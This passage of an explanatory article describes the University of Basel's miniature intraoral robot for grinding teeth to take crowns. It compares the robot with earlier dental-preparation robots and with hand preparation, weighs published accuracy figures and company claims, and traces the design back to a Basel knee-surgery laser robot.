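# The University of Basel's miniature robot for preparing teeth for crowns

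## How a tooth is prepared for a crown

The Miniature Intraoral Robot (MIR) is a prototype designed to sit on a patient's teeth and grind one of them to a shape planned on a computer, so that a dentist can fit a crown, a cap that replaces the outer surface of a damaged tooth. The University of Basel presented the robot on 23 June 2026, and SWI swissinfo.ch reported it the same day in *Swiss mini-robot set to prepare teeth for crowns* (2026). In the university's announcement, *A mini robot to simplify dental treatment*, Jacobs (2026) compared the device, which measures 43 by 26 by 28 millimetres, to a wine cork. Its motors stay outside the mouth. Basel's engineers developed it with the universities of Zurich and Bern and the company Camlog Biotechnologies. It has cut model teeth of synthetic resin and a ceramic about as hard as enamel, but never a patient's tooth.

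### From decay to cemented crown

Dentists use a crown when decay, injury or wear leaves too little sound tooth to hold a filling. The usual treatment takes several appointments. The dentist first removes the decay and fills the hole. The next step is tooth preparation, which the robot would take over. The dentist uses a bur, the rotating tip of the dental drill, to grind down the top of the tooth and then its sides, leaving a narrow ledge or curve around the tooth near the gum. The outer edge of that ledge is the finish line, where the crown must end. *Innovative Mini Robot for Dentistry*, the University of Zurich's account by Jacobs and Nyfeler, describes the treatment in much the same way.

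The dentist then copies the shape of the prepared tooth with either a silicone impression or an intraoral scan, a three-dimensional surface model made with a handheld optical scanner. A temporary crown covers the tooth while a laboratory uses the copy to make the permanent one. At a later appointment, the dentist removes the temporary crown and cements the permanent one in place.

Aljareh, Alhouri and Kadhim (2026), in *The Influence of Preparation Design in Biologically Oriented Preparation and Horizontal Preparation*, describe the grinding routine in detail, based on an experiment in which one expert prepared 160 acrylic teeth by hand. The operator first cut guide grooves, half as deep as the bur was wide, and then ground away the material between them. To check the depth during cutting, the operator put a silicone mould of the tooth's outline back in place and measured the space under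 it by eye, using a thin probe marked in millimetres. The operator then used fine burs to smooth the surfaces and round the edges.

### What the dimensions are for

A preparation for a ceramic crown on a back tooth commonly removes 1 to 2 millimetres from the top and 1 to 1.5 millimetres from the sides. The crown has to fit into that space, so the depth of the cut limits the crown's thickness, and a crown that is too thin breaks under chewing. The minimum thickness depends on the material, and Seidel, Johannes and colleagues (2025) collected the manufacturers' figures in *Quantitative analysis of substance removal during tooth preparation for full ceramic restorations*. Lithium disilicate, a glass ceramic, needs 1.0 millimetre at the top and at the edge if the dentist bonds it with adhesive, and 1.5 millimetres with conventional cement. Some grades of zirconia, a much stronger ceramic, need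 only 0.5 millimetres. A zirconia core covered with porcelain needs more, and Aljareh and colleagues allowed 1.5 to 2 millimetres at the top for such crowns.

To make room for a crown, a dentist cuts away part of the tooth. At the tooth's centre is the pulp, living tissue that contains nerves and blood vessels. *Influence of Augmented Reality Appliances on Tooth Preparation Designs*, which tested a visual aid for the job, warns that cutting too much can damage the pulp and cutting too little can result in a poorer restoration. The tooth cannot regrow its enamel or regain its shape, so a dentist can correct a cut that is too shallow but not one that is too deep.

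The walls of a prepared tooth lean inward towards the top. The angle between one wall and the tooth's long axis is called the taper. Without any taper, the crown would jam on its way down, and a wall that leans outward (an undercut) stops it from going on at all. Too much taper makes the tooth cone-shaped, so the crown slips off easily. *Effect of Tooth Position on Molar Zirconia Crown Restoration* (2025) reviews laboratory work by Jorgensen in 1955 and Kaufman in 1961, which found that the force holding a crown on falls as the taper increases.

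Dentists usually quote the convergence angle, the angle between two opposite walls, which is twice the taper when the walls lean equally. Seidel and colleagues give 16 degrees as a common recommendation, which means a taper of 8 degrees. *Assessment of Tooth Preparations Submitted to Dental Laboratories* (Sadid-Zadeh, Sahraoui and colleagues, 2021) cites a range of 10 to 20 degrees, provided the walls are at least 4 millimetres high on molars and 3 on premolars. The height matters because a short cone holds a crown less firmly than a tall one. On a wall 4 millimetres high, a taper of 8 degrees moves the top edge inward by 0.56 millimetres, and a taper of 16 degrees moves it by 1.15.

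The two main forms of finish line are the chamfer, which curves into the wall, and the shoulder, which is a flatter ledge. *Influence of intraoral scanner type on the marginal fit* used the criteria of a United States dental licensing examination, which allow a width between 0.5 and 1.5 millimetres. The width leaves room for enough material at the crown's edge, and a smooth line is one the laboratory can reproduce. Sadid-Zadeh and colleagues point out that a milling machine with a cutting tool 1 millimetre across cannot copy a ragged edge or a sharp inner corner, so a crown made for such a tooth fits badly.

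The usual measure of fit at this edge is the marginal gap, the distance between the edge of the crown and the finish line. *Marginal fit, internal adaptation, and thermocycling effects* (Rajesh, Paulraj and Maiti, 2026) lists leakage, bacteria under the crown, dissolving cement and new decay as consequences of a poor fit. Its tests used model milk teeth, but the mechanism is the same in adult teeth.

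### How much of the tooth goes

Seidel and colleagues calculated how much of a tooth is removed to fit a crown. They scanned a plastic upper first molar and wrote a script that subtracted a preparation from the scan, then ran it with 720 combinations of taper, chamfer depth, finish-line height and reduction of the top. They measured the loss as a percentage of the volume of the natural crown, the part of the tooth above the cementoenamel junction, where the enamel ends and the root begins. Preparing for a full crown with a taper of 8 degrees removed 43.0 per cent when the crown material needed to be 0.5 millimetres thick, 55.3 per cent at 1.0 millimetre and 65.1 per cent at 1.5 millimetres. Preparing for a partial crown, which stops higher up the tooth, removed 27.3 per cent at 1.0 millimetre. The height of the finish line had the largest effect. Lowering it from 2 millimetres above the junction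 to 1 millimetre increased the volume removed by 8.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

A higher figure circulated in news about the robot. In July 2026, HotHardware's *Mini Robot Dentist Fits Inside Your Mouth To Precision Drill For Crowns* said, without giving a source, that standard manual procedures frequently destroy "up to 75.6%" of a tooth's original structure. The figure comes from Edelhoff and Sorensen's 2002 paper on back teeth. Seidel and colleagues quote the paper's range for full crowns as 67.5 to 75.6 per cent by weight, and Aljareh and colleagues link the top of the range to metal-ceramic crowns, which have a metal core under porcelain. Other dental papers, including *Fracture resistance of different overlay designs with novel lithium disilicate materials*, have since repeated the range as a general fact about crowns.

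Edelhoff and Sorensen's companion paper on front teeth, *Tooth structure removal associated with various preparation designs for anterior teeth* (2002), shows how they measured such figures. They prepared ten resin model teeth for each design, cut off the root at the cementoenamel junction and weighed what was left. Full crowns removed 63 to 72 per cent, with the metal-ceramic design taking 1.4 millimetres off the sides. The 75.6 per cent is therefore a share of the part above the root, although HotHardware described it as a share of the tooth, and it applies to metal-ceramic crowns, which require the most removal. These have also become less common. Sadid-Zadeh and colleagues report that metal-ceramic made up 65 per cent of single-tooth restorations in 2007 but only 20 per cent of the output of one of the largest American laboratories in 2012.

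Another problem with using the figure to argue for a robot is that a robot following the same plan perfectly would remove about the same amount. Almost all the loss comes from the design, since the crown needs its 1 or 1.5 millimetres whoever does the cutting.

Published percentages of tooth removed also differ because researchers include different parts of the tooth in the total. Aljareh and colleagues found 31.3 per cent by weight for solid zirconia crowns and 42.6 per cent for porcelain-covered ones, but they counted 2 millimetres of root as part of the tooth, which lowers the percentage. Seidel and colleagues cite two studies by Al-Fouzan that found 28.3 and 49.9 per cent, and suspect that the first figure is low because it included the root. Both Seidel's team and Aljareh's also used intact model teeth, whereas in a real patient some of what the bur removes is old filling.

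### How far hand preparations vary

In surveys of real preparations, dentists tapered teeth more than textbooks advise. Seidel and colleagues cite one analysis of 285 preparations from two practices, in which convergence averaged 22.9 degrees, and another of 690, in which it averaged 30.5 degrees on plaster models and 32.9 on intraoral scans. Sadid-Zadeh and colleagues collected 392 digital models that dentists had sent to three laboratories around Buffalo, New York, for zirconia crowns on back teeth. Convergence exceeded 20 degrees in 350 of them, the walls were too short in 273, and about two thirds had an undercut. The finish line averaged 0.62 millimetres wide and ranged from 0 to 2.3 millimetres.

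*Effect of Tooth Position on Molar Zirconia Crown Restoration* covers 238 preparations by nineteen specialists, whom the researchers had trained to follow the same procedure. Convergence still varied widely, with means ranging from 11 degrees on the upper right first premolar to 36 degrees on the lower left second molar, where the standard deviation was 20 degrees.

Unsteady hands may not explain all of this. The surveys don't separate the effect of the dentist's skill from that of the tooth's position and shape, and a second molar is hard to reach and often short even before it is cut. The expert in Damascus, working on acrylic teeth outside the mouth, kept the taper at 6 degrees, with a tolerance of 0.85 degrees. This suggests, but does not prove, that cramped access causes much of the error. A comparison with a robot would also need a plan for each tooth against which to measure the cut,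 and the surveys have none. Ronald Jung, the Zurich clinic director who had the idea for the MIR, names variation in manual preparation as a reason for building it. But he also said in a Dental Tribune interview, *Miniature intra-oral robot could transform restorative dentistry workflows*, that the prototype's measurements do not yet allow a direct comparison with hand work.

Seidel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much tooth cutting closer to the plan could preserve. With 1 millimetre of ceramic, preparing a tooth for a full crown removes 55.3 per cent of the natural crown at the recommended taper of 8 degrees and 61.2 per cent at 14 degrees. A chamfer 0.2 millimetres deeper than planned increases the loss by at most 4.5 percentage points. These differences matter when little of the tooth remains, but they are much smaller than the 28-point difference between a full and a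 partial crown, a choice the dentist makes before drilling.

### Crowns in one visit

Some patients already get a permanent crown on the day of the preparation. The dentist grinds the tooth by hand, scans it, and designs the crown in software, and a small milling machine in the practice carves the crown from a block of ceramic. The carving takes about 15 minutes, according to Park (2026) in *New Dental Robot Drills Teeth by Clamping Onto Them*. Once the crown is finished and polished, the dentist cements it, so the patient doesn't need a temporary crown or a second appointment. The method is well established; Aljareh and colleagues cite a 2010 clinical evaluation of such crowns by Fasbinder and colleagues.

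Basel's announcement compares the MIR with the slow route through an outside laboratory. Fewer appointments, the robot's main selling point, would be a clear gain over that route. For a practice that owns a milling machine, the benefit would have to be something else, perhaps less time in the chair or seeing the finished crown beforehand.

In both existing routes, the dentist cuts the tooth before the crown is made, so the crown's maker can fit it to whatever shape the dentist produced, even one with a taper of 14 degrees. The Zurich plan is to make the crown first and then cut the tooth to match it. The room for error is small. According to Dental Economics' *What is the best type of crown prep?*, a typical laboratory leaves about 60 micrometres (0.06 millimetres) between crown and tooth along the walls, and up to 0.5 millimetres over the top.

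### Four ways to state an error

A robot's accuracy can look quite different depending on which measure its makers report. Positioning error is the distance between where the tool should be and where it is, and engineers report its mean, its maximum or both. Repeatability is how closely the robot returns to the same point or path when it repeats a command, whether or not that point is the right one. Root mean square (RMS) deviation measures how far the achieved surface is from the planned one. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the two surfaces, measured at many points, and the squaring gives large errors more weight.

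Suppose two robots are each told five times to cut a wall exactly 1 millimetre deep. Robot A cuts 0.10 millimetres too deep the first four times and 0.30 millimetres too deep the fifth time. Robot B cuts 0.14 millimetres too deep every time. In the table, repeatability is the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of the cuts from their own average. The RMS deviation is calculated with each cut as one point on the surface.

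| Measure (mm) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Maximum error | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Repeatability | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| RMS deviation | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Robots A and B have the same mean error, but Robot B is far better because its error is constant. A technician can remove it by setting the robot to cut 0.14 millimetres less. The same correction would make Robot A's mean depth right but still leave one cut in five 0.16 millimetres too deep. Reporting only the mean error would hide this difference. Real machines also have maximum errors well above their mean. For an earlier Basel mechanism, a University of Basel (2023) fact sheet gives a mean error of 0.07 millimetres and a maximum of 0.176.

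The maximum error matters especially for a tooth, because a single high spot can keep a crown from seating. The direction of the error matters too, but the RMS error doesn't show it, because squaring gives the same result for a cut 0.1 millimetres too shallow as for one 0.1 millimetres too deep. A cut that is too shallow may keep a premade crown from seating fully, while one that is too deep leaves less tooth and a thicker layer of cement.

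### Moving the bur, and knowing where it is

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a robot can move or turn its tool. A free object has six, three for sliding and three for turning. A spinning bur needs at most five, because turning it about its own axis changes nothing. Drilling a straight hole for an implant takes only one movement, inward, once the drill points the right way. Preparing a tooth is harder because it means shaping a three-dimensional surface, a contrast with simple drilling paths that *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* (2026) also draws. The bur needs two horizontal sliding movements to travel around the tooth and a third to move up and down. Tilting it would add two more, but a designer can avoid them by using a tapered bur, which leaves a sloping wall when it is held upright and moved around the tooth.

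Under open-loop control, the robot moves its tool as commanded without measuring where it ends up. Under closed-loop control, a sensor measures the tool's position, the controller compares it with the plan, and the motors correct the difference, many times a second. A dentist also works in a closed loop, looking at and probing the tooth before cutting a little more.

The MIR prototype runs in open loop. According to ADA Morning Huddle's *Is mini robot the future of crown placement preparation?*, a news summary from the American Dental Association, the encoders, which measure how far each motor has turned, are on the distant motors, and the robot's joints have none. The controller therefore cannot detect any twist in a flexible shaft, play in a joint or bending of the mechanism as the bur presses on the tooth. If any of these shifts the bur by a tenth of a millimetre, the robot keeps cutting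 in the wrong place.

Robots usually perform better when they use sensor feedback to correct their movements. HospiMedica's *Surgical Micro-Robot Sees and Corrects Movements from Within* describes a small robot with a camera under its moving platform. The robot followed paths with an RMS error of 7.5 micrometres and consistently performed better with the camera's feedback than without it. However, it was built for fine manipulation, and grinding enamel loads the tool differently. A dental version would also need sensors that fit in a device the size of a cork and keep working amid water and debris.

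## Other robots that prepare teeth, 2013 to 2026

Patients breathe, swallow and sometimes flinch, so a robot that cuts a tooth has to keep its position relative to the tooth while following its cutting plan. Some engineers fasten the robot to the teeth, so that it moves with the head. Others stand the robot beside the chair and track the head with cameras. The MIR is fastened to the teeth, as were at least two earlier robots.

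### Lasers fixed to the tooth

The earliest of these machines, from Beihang University and Peking University's dental school in Beijing, cut teeth with a laser instead of a bur. A laser beam doesn't push on the tooth, so the mechanism that aims it doesn't have to withstand cutting forces.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Preliminary experiments of a miniature robotic system for tooth ablation*, built a prototype measuring 108 by 56 by 43 millimetres, about eight times the volume of the MIR. They judged it small enough to use close to a patient's mouth, but not inside it. Fast-turning mirrors swept the laser beam across the tooth at 1,000 millimetres per second, and a small motor moved the point of focus in and out under closed-loop control. Nanosecond pulses cut aluminium and zirconia but charred the tooth. Picosecond pulses, roughly a thousand times shorter, carved a cylinder out of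 a tooth without charring it. Liu, Watanabe and Ichikawa (2023), in the review *Robotics in Dentistry*, describe LaserBot, a laser device from 2013 that could sit on any tooth. It probably belongs to the same project.

By 2016 the Beijing researchers had a full system, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues described that year in *An automatic tooth preparation technique*. They fastened a 3D-printed fixture over the target tooth and its neighbours, sealed it with silicone rubber and docked the robot to it. The fixture also shielded the neighbouring teeth and the gum from the laser beam. A jointed arm carried the beam to the robot and could follow small movements of the head. To give the robot the tooth's position, the researchers scanned the teeth twice, once bare and once with the fixture on, and lined up the two scans on the surfaces they shared.

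The software divided the material to be removed into thin slices, and the beam swept over them from the top down. After every five passes, the lens moved forward by 46 micrometres. The researchers tried this on 15 freshly extracted human first molars, set in the jaw of a dummy head used for dental training. Cutting took 17 minutes on average, and the average shape error ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 millimetres. The researchers planned to remove 2 millimetres from the top of each tooth, but all 15 teeth lost slightly more, 2.097 millimetres on average.

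*A preliminary study on a tooth preparation robot* (Yuan and Lyu, 2019) appears to report the same experiment in more detail. The depth had a standard deviation of only 0.022 millimetres, so nearly all of the 0.097-millimetre error was constant and could be corrected. The error in the convergence angle was also mostly constant, with an average of 7 degrees instead of the intended 6. One possible cause of the depth error is that the depth depends on counting slices. On five spare teeth, Yuan and Lyu found that five passes removed 45 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 3.55. Going down 2 millimetres takes about 44 steps of that size, so an extra 2 micrometres or so per step would account for the whole depth error.

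A more basic limit was that the laser could only make preparations without a shoulder, the ledge that ceramic crowns need. Such preparations are for crowns that taper to a thin edge, and Yuan and Lyu had designed theirs for cast metal. They also wrote that the safety provisions were unfinished and that the system could not yet show the operator the cutting in real time. Extracted teeth have no living pulp for the laser to overheat, and *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* lists temperature control and discoloured surfaces among the method's problems.

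The laser was also slow, because it had to vaporise everything it removed. Cutting around a larger piece and lifting it away would be faster, but the piece blocks the light from reaching the bottom of the cut. Yuan, Liang and Lyu (2021), in *A Novel Method for Adjusting the Taper and Adaption*, later worked on the taper and fit of preparations made with a femtosecond laser, which has even shorter pulses.

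### Robot arms with an ordinary drill

Other researchers kept the dental drill and put it on a robot arm. The first careful comparison with hand work was for veneers, thin porcelain shells that a dentist bonds to the front of a tooth after removing only fractions of a millimetre from it. In *In vitro evaluation of accuracy and precision of automated robotic tooth preparation* (2015), Otani, Raigrodski and colleagues had a robot arm prepare ten model upper front teeth and a clinician prepare another ten freehand. They first scanned every tooth and designed the preparation on the scan. The arm held an electric handpiece with a round diamond bur 0.9 millimetres across, while the clinician could choose among several burs.

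Overall, the robot's cuts deviated from the design by an average of 0.133 millimetres and the clinician's by 0.112, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). The clinician was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.141 millimetres against the robot's 0.185. At the finish line, however, the robot was both closer to the design and more consistent. Its weaker result elsewhere may be partly due to its single small bur, because a round tip leaves ridges on a broad surface.

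In the 2020s, Sun and colleagues in China developed another arm with a conventional handpiece, first for veneers and then for full crowns. *Coverage Planning* reviews their work. They removed tooth material in layers, studied which grinding settings suited cracked teeth, and wrote planning software that predicted how much material would remain and how much the system would bend under load. They mostly tested the arm on isolated teeth, without neighbouring teeth or a cheek.

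### Perceptive's announcement of 2024

In July 2024 Perceptive, a start-up in Boston, announced the "world's first fully automated dental procedure on a human". The announcement described a process that starts with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to build a three-dimensional image of the inside of a tooth. Software then plans the treatment and a robot arm carries it out. The announcement included no measurements of the prepared tooth or the crown's fit.

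Everyone the announcement quoted in support had a tie to Perceptive. Stephen Thorne runs PDS Health, an investor in the company, and the dentist Edward Zuckerberg had also invested. Karim Zaklama sat on the company's clinical advisory board. German Gallucci heads restorative dentistry at Harvard's dental school, a partner of the company, and later co-wrote Perceptive's clinical study.

The often-repeated figure of 15 minutes also comes from the announcement, in which Perceptive wrote that the system "aims to" complete tasks such as crown placements in that time. The headline of Popular Science's *Robot dentist can prep a tooth crown in 15 minutes* presented this aim as an ability, although the article itself was sceptical. RoboHorizon's *Robot Dentist Preps Human Tooth for a Crown in Just 15 Minutes* (2026) presented it as the time the procedure on the patient had taken. Y Combinator's *Perceptive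 Technologies*, a profile by one of the company's early backers, promises surgery in one minute.

### SARP and its first six patients

Clinical data followed in June 2025, in *First in-human intervention using a semi-automated robot for tooth restorative treatment* (Ciriello, Gallucci and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested a machine called SARP (semi-automated robotic tooth preparation system) and named Perceptive Technologies as its maker. Four of the six authors, including Perceptive's founder Chris Ciriello, worked for the company, and the other two were at Harvard. One of the four, Jacob Rosen, appears to be the J. Rosen who co-wrote the 2015 veneer study. The paper described the system as semi-automated, where earlier it had been called "fully automated", and mentioned OCT, the first step of the process in the 2024 announcement, only as a future addition.

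The study took place at a private dental clinic in Barranquilla, Colombia. At the first visit, the dentist scanned the patient's teeth with an ordinary intraoral scanner. The scan was used to simulate the finished preparation, and the dentist reviewed and approved the simulation. Before the second visit, the team 3D-printed an insert to fit the patient's teeth and made a zirconia crown to match the simulated preparation.

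At the second visit, the dentist gave a local anaesthetic, placed a clamp with the printed insert over at least three teeth and attached the robot to it. Another scan, combined with the robot's joint angles, aligned the planned path with the real tooth. Software then simulated the movements to check that the handpiece would not hit the clamp or the opposing teeth. The dentist started the cutting with a foot pedal and held it down throughout, because releasing it stopped the drill and the robot's movement, but otherwise only watched.

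A suspended support arm carried the robot's weight, so the robot could move with the patient's head while the clamp held it in place relative to the tooth. Ciriello and colleagues compare the clamp to the finger that a dentist rests on nearby teeth to steady the drill. This arrangement needs no cameras to track the head or software to correct for its movement.

Seven patients enrolled, but the team withdrew one because the clamp would not fit without touching the cheek. The table gives the RMS deviations for the other six, in micrometres. Where the neighbouring teeth have two values, there is one for each side.

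| Patient | Shape only | Shape and position | Neighbouring teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 81.5 | 66.7 and 95.3 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 104.4 | 56 and 91.7 |
| 3 | 45.1 | 109.7 | 101.2 and 0 |
| 4 | 44.3 | 96.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 68.5 | 123.4 |
| 7 | 28.6 | 90.3 | 149.4 |

The mean for shape was 39 micrometres, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The mean of the next column works out at 92. Both columns use the same scans of the same teeth and differ only in how the software lined up the scan with the plan. For the first column, it moved and turned the scan until the prepared surfaces matched the planned ones as closely as possible. A tooth cut to exactly the right shape but a tenth of a millimetre too far back would show almost no error, because the software would slide it forward before measuring. For the second column, the software lined up the biting surfaces of the adjacent teeth,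 which don't move, so a misplaced preparation shows up as an error. If errors of shape and position are independent, their squares add, and position alone contributed about 83 micrometres.

An error in shape can stop a premade crown from sliding all the way down, and an error in position can make it press on the next tooth, leave a gap or meet the opposing teeth too early. In all six patients, the errors were within the limits the team had set of 120 micrometres for shape and 200 with position included. Perceptive's technology chief, Phillip Getto, said in *The Emerging Face of Digital Dentistry*, in Communications of the ACM, that the robot cuts to about 30 micrometres. Only one of the six patients had an error that low, and only for shape.

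Five of the six crowns received a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for fit, and the dentist cemented them permanently at the same visit. A score of 4 allowed minor adjustments. The investigators gave the scores at their own discretion, and the paper gives no measurements of marginal gaps. The sixth crown fitted only partly at its edge and against the opposing teeth, so it served as a temporary one and the patient needed another. Ciriello and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a manufacturing fault in the crown, not to the cutting, and they may well be right.

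In five patients, the team could see no damage to the neighbouring teeth with the naked eye. Patient 7 had minor visible damage, which was expected because the dentist had approved a plan that shaved a little off the adjacent tooth to make room. However, the last column of the table shows deviations on the neighbouring teeth in five of the six patients. Scanning errors could explain part of them, but some could also be shallow nicks in the enamel, which are easy to miss by eye.

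#### Limits of the study

The study had no control group of comparable teeth prepared by hand and measured in the same way, so the results cannot show that SARP cuts more accurately than a dentist. The paper names no funder. Besides employing authors on the paper, Perceptive helped train the clinic, which took about three hours, and its staff supported the dentist when needed.

No adverse events occurred, but six patients are too few to establish safety, because the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Follow-up lasted about two weeks, which is too short for new decay or a loose crown to appear.

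The patients were also comparatively easy to treat. All needed a crown on an upper back tooth, and the study excluded anyone with crowded teeth at the site, existing crowns or implants in that quarter of the mouth, or an amalgam filling in the tooth itself. Patients also had to open their mouths at least 45 millimetres. Yuan and colleagues give the usual range as 25 to 50 millimetres, so this requirement alone could rule out many people. Everyone reported feeling no pain, though the anaesthetic would account for much of that. Most also said they were relaxed, but the study had excluded people with high dental anxiety.

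Ciriello and colleagues write that the robot shortens treatment but give no treatment times. These patients made three visits, for the scan, the cutting and a check-up, which is no fewer than for an ordinary crown. The advantage was that five of them never wore a temporary crown. A practice could save a visit by scanning the teeth at a routine appointment, if the patient had one at the right time.

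#### Perceptive in late 2026

Perceptive has not yet sold the robot in the United States. RankmyAI's *Perceptive Technologies* (2026), a profile on a company-ranking site, uses data from October 2026 and describes prototypes that are being tested and lack clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such profiles can be out of date, but Becker's *3 dental technologies earning FDA clearance* (2026) doesn't include the company either.

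The scanner may well reach dentists before the robot. Perceptive announced in October 2024 that it had completed a feasibility study of the scanner with PDS Health. In January 2025 Dental Innovation Alliance, one of Perceptive's investors, named selling the scanner as a next step, alongside further work on the robot, in *DIA Backs Perceptive to Launch a New Era of Robotic Dentistry*. A registry entry from July 2025, *Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) Based Intraoral Scanner*, describes another planned study of the scanner, with 70 people, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry lists a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Ciriello and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were planning larger, controlled trials of the robot, but no results have appeared so far.

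### Cameras instead of a clamp

A clamp has to grip sound teeth, and it takes up room in the mouth. Optical tracking avoids both problems. Cameras film a cluster of markers fixed rigidly to the patient's head or teeth, and software calculates the cluster's position and angle many times a second. Calibration beforehand gives the tooth's position relative to the markers, so the controller can move the arm to follow the tooth.

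A robot arm that follows a moving head always lags slightly behind it. Pisla, Bulbucan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Motion Compensation for Dynamic Dental Implant Surgery*, measured this delay using two robot arms. One arm moved a 3D-printed head in set patterns, while the other tried to hold a dental handpiece at a fixed point on the head. Six cameras tracked markers 120 times a second. The tracking error stayed below 0.2 millimetres, and the delay was about 25 milliseconds. In that time, a head moving at 10 millimetres per second travels a quarter of a millimetre.

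The arm's own inertia added more. When the head turned and slid at the same time, the handpiece stayed within 1.5 millimetres of its target at the slowest speed, 5 millimetres per second. At 20 and 30 millimetres per second, the average error exceeded 2.5 millimetres and peaks approached 3.5. The paper's abstract, which gives an error below 1.5 millimetres for all movements, doesn't match these results. Pisla and colleagues were working towards implant surgery, where they treat an error of 1 millimetre at the entry point as acceptable. For a crown preparation, the error must be roughly a tenth of that. Pisla and colleagues did no drilling in their tests and kept every marker in full view of the cameras, which is harder to do around a working dentist.

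The largest comparison of a tracked robot with manual crown preparation appeared in April 2026. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Robotic System for Full Crown Preparation*, combined a robot arm with infrared tracking and their own planning software. They 3D-printed 22 identical models of three lower back teeth and assigned 11 to the robot. For the other 11, they used a step-by-step manual guide method rather than ordinary freehand drilling.

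The robot's RMS error over the whole preparation was 0.18 millimetres, against 0.33 with the guides. The errors were 0.15 and 0.27 millimetres on the side walls, and 0.20 and 0.38 on the top, where both methods did worst. The relative difference was largest at the chamfer, where the errors were 0.12 and 0.30 millimetres. The 2015 veneer robot had also performed best at the finish line, and these two independent results suggest that robots may have an advantage there. The robot took 350 seconds on average, against 584 for the guide method, and its times varied far less, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 90. All the tests were on models, so they did not measure how well the system would track a living patient.

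Some websites have given Perceptive credit for this study. RoboHorizon wrote that a peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Dentistry* in January 2026 had described Perceptive's procedure in detail. It seems to mean the paper by Fang and colleagues at China's Air Force Medical University and Beihang University, whose study involved no patients. MedBound Times' *AI-Powered Robotic System Performs Tooth Crown Preparation in Minutes* cites the right authors but includes Perceptive's 15-minute claim in its description of their system. Two of Fang's co-authors, Shizhu Bai and Yimin Zhao, have since led a study of an autonomous robot that cuts sockets in the jawbone for transplanted teeth, according to AlphaGalileo's *One Step Closer to Efficient Autonomous Dental Surgery* (2026).

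*Coverage Planning*, from Tsinghua and Peking universities, followed in August 2026. Its robot is an industrial arm with a standard high-speed dental handpiece, and a camera system locates the tooth from a marker attached to the dental arch. The planning software does not let the bur cross the finish line. Where the gap to the next tooth is too narrow, the bur cuts deeper into the prepared tooth rather than risk damaging the neighbour, whereas SARP's plan for patient 7 did the opposite. *Coverage Planning*'s software also turns the handpiece around the bur's axis so that the body of the handpiece points out of the mouth, away from the cheek.

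The researchers cut one molar in a phantom head and measured it in the same two ways as the SARP team. The RMS error was 0.117 millimetres for shape alone and 0.321 with position included. With the scans lined up on the uncut teeth, one spot was 0.757 millimetres too high and another was 0.511 too deep. The researchers chose low cutting speeds, so the planned path took 28 minutes for a molar and about 41 minutes each for an incisor and a canine.

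By the same calculation as for SARP, position alone accounts for about 0.30 millimetres of this robot's error, more than three times the figure for the clamped robot, even though nothing should have moved the phantom head. The comparison favours fastening the robot to the teeth, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model tooth and the two robots differ in much besides how they hold position. The University of Zurich makes a similar case for the MIR, contrasting it with existing dental robots, which it describes as mounted on large outside arms and either restraining the patient or needing a navigation system. That description fits the 2026 machines from Fang's team and Tsinghua, but the Peking laser and SARP had already used the teeth as an anchor.

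## The Basel bone-cutting robot behind the design, 2017 to 2022

The MIR's technology comes from a robot for knee surgery. *Miniature robot control for minimally invasive tooth preparation*, the University of Basel's 2024 advertisement for a student project, describes the dental robot as based on earlier technology from the university's BIROMED-Lab but does not name that technology. The university's 2023 fact sheet, *Miniature Robot with Submillimetre Accuracy for Surgical Tool Positioning*, lists robotic dentistry among the applications under study for a small mechanism that Manuela Eugster, Georg Rauter and colleagues had built to move a laser over bone. Eugster and Rauter belong to the dental robot's team, as Nyfeler describes it, and so does Yukiko Tomooka, who worked on the knee robot as a doctoral student.

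### Cutting bone through a small opening

When arthritis has worn out only one side of a knee, a surgeon can replace that side alone. The surgeon has to cut the bone to fit the implant, and an implant that is slightly out of place may wear out early. Saws, drills and mills can push on the bone with up to 21 newtons of force, so the instruments have to be sturdy and need room to move. A laser removes bone in small bursts and barely pushes on it. But to cut deep, the beam has to pass along the same line many times in steps of less than a millimetre, which is very hard to do by hand.

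CARLO, a robot for open surgery that the Basel company Advanced Osteotomy Tools made available in 2021, carries its bone-cutting laser on a large arm and needs a clear line of sight to the bone, as Eugster, Duverney and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robotic Endoscope System for Future Application in Minimally Invasive Laser Osteotomy*. The university's researchers wanted to cut bone with a laser through a small incision.

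In *Miniature parallel robot with submillimeter positioning accuracy for minimally invasive laser osteotomy*, Eugster, Merlet and colleagues (2021) set two targets for the part that would move the laser. It had to be less than 8 millimetres high, because measurements in donated bodies suggested that a knee has about that much room above the bone. Its positioning error had to stay below 0.25 millimetres, half the width of the planned laser spot. With an error that small, each pulse still removes the planned point, so a row of pulses forms a continuous cut.

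Many keyhole instruments bend near the tip to point at their target, so the space above it must fit the full length of their last stiff segment. Eugster and colleagues instead laid their robot flat along the bone. An optical fibre carries light along the robot's length, and a small mirror tilted at 45 degrees reflects the beam down onto the bone. The space needed above the bone therefore depends mainly on the robot's height.

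### Fastening the robot to the patient

The other part of the answer was to attach the robot to the bone, which surgeons and engineers had already tried on the spine. *Bone-Mounted Miniature Robot for Surgical Procedures* (Shoham, Burman and colleagues, 2003) described MARS, a 200-gram robot about 7 centimetres tall that a surgeon clamps to a vertebra. Like the dental robots fastened to teeth, MARS moves with the patient and needs no tracking. Shoham and colleagues noted that the robot can be small because many operations, including dental surgery, take place within a few centimetres.

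MARS aimed a guide and locked itself in place, and the surgeon drilled. The robot's positioning was accurate to better than 0.1 millimetres. When a surgeon drilled through the guide into a pig's spine, the entry points were 0.2 millimetres from the plan on average and 0.48 at most. Some of the extra error probably came from the force of drilling, since Shoham and colleagues found that the materials of the clamp, robot and guide strongly affected how far the assembly bent.

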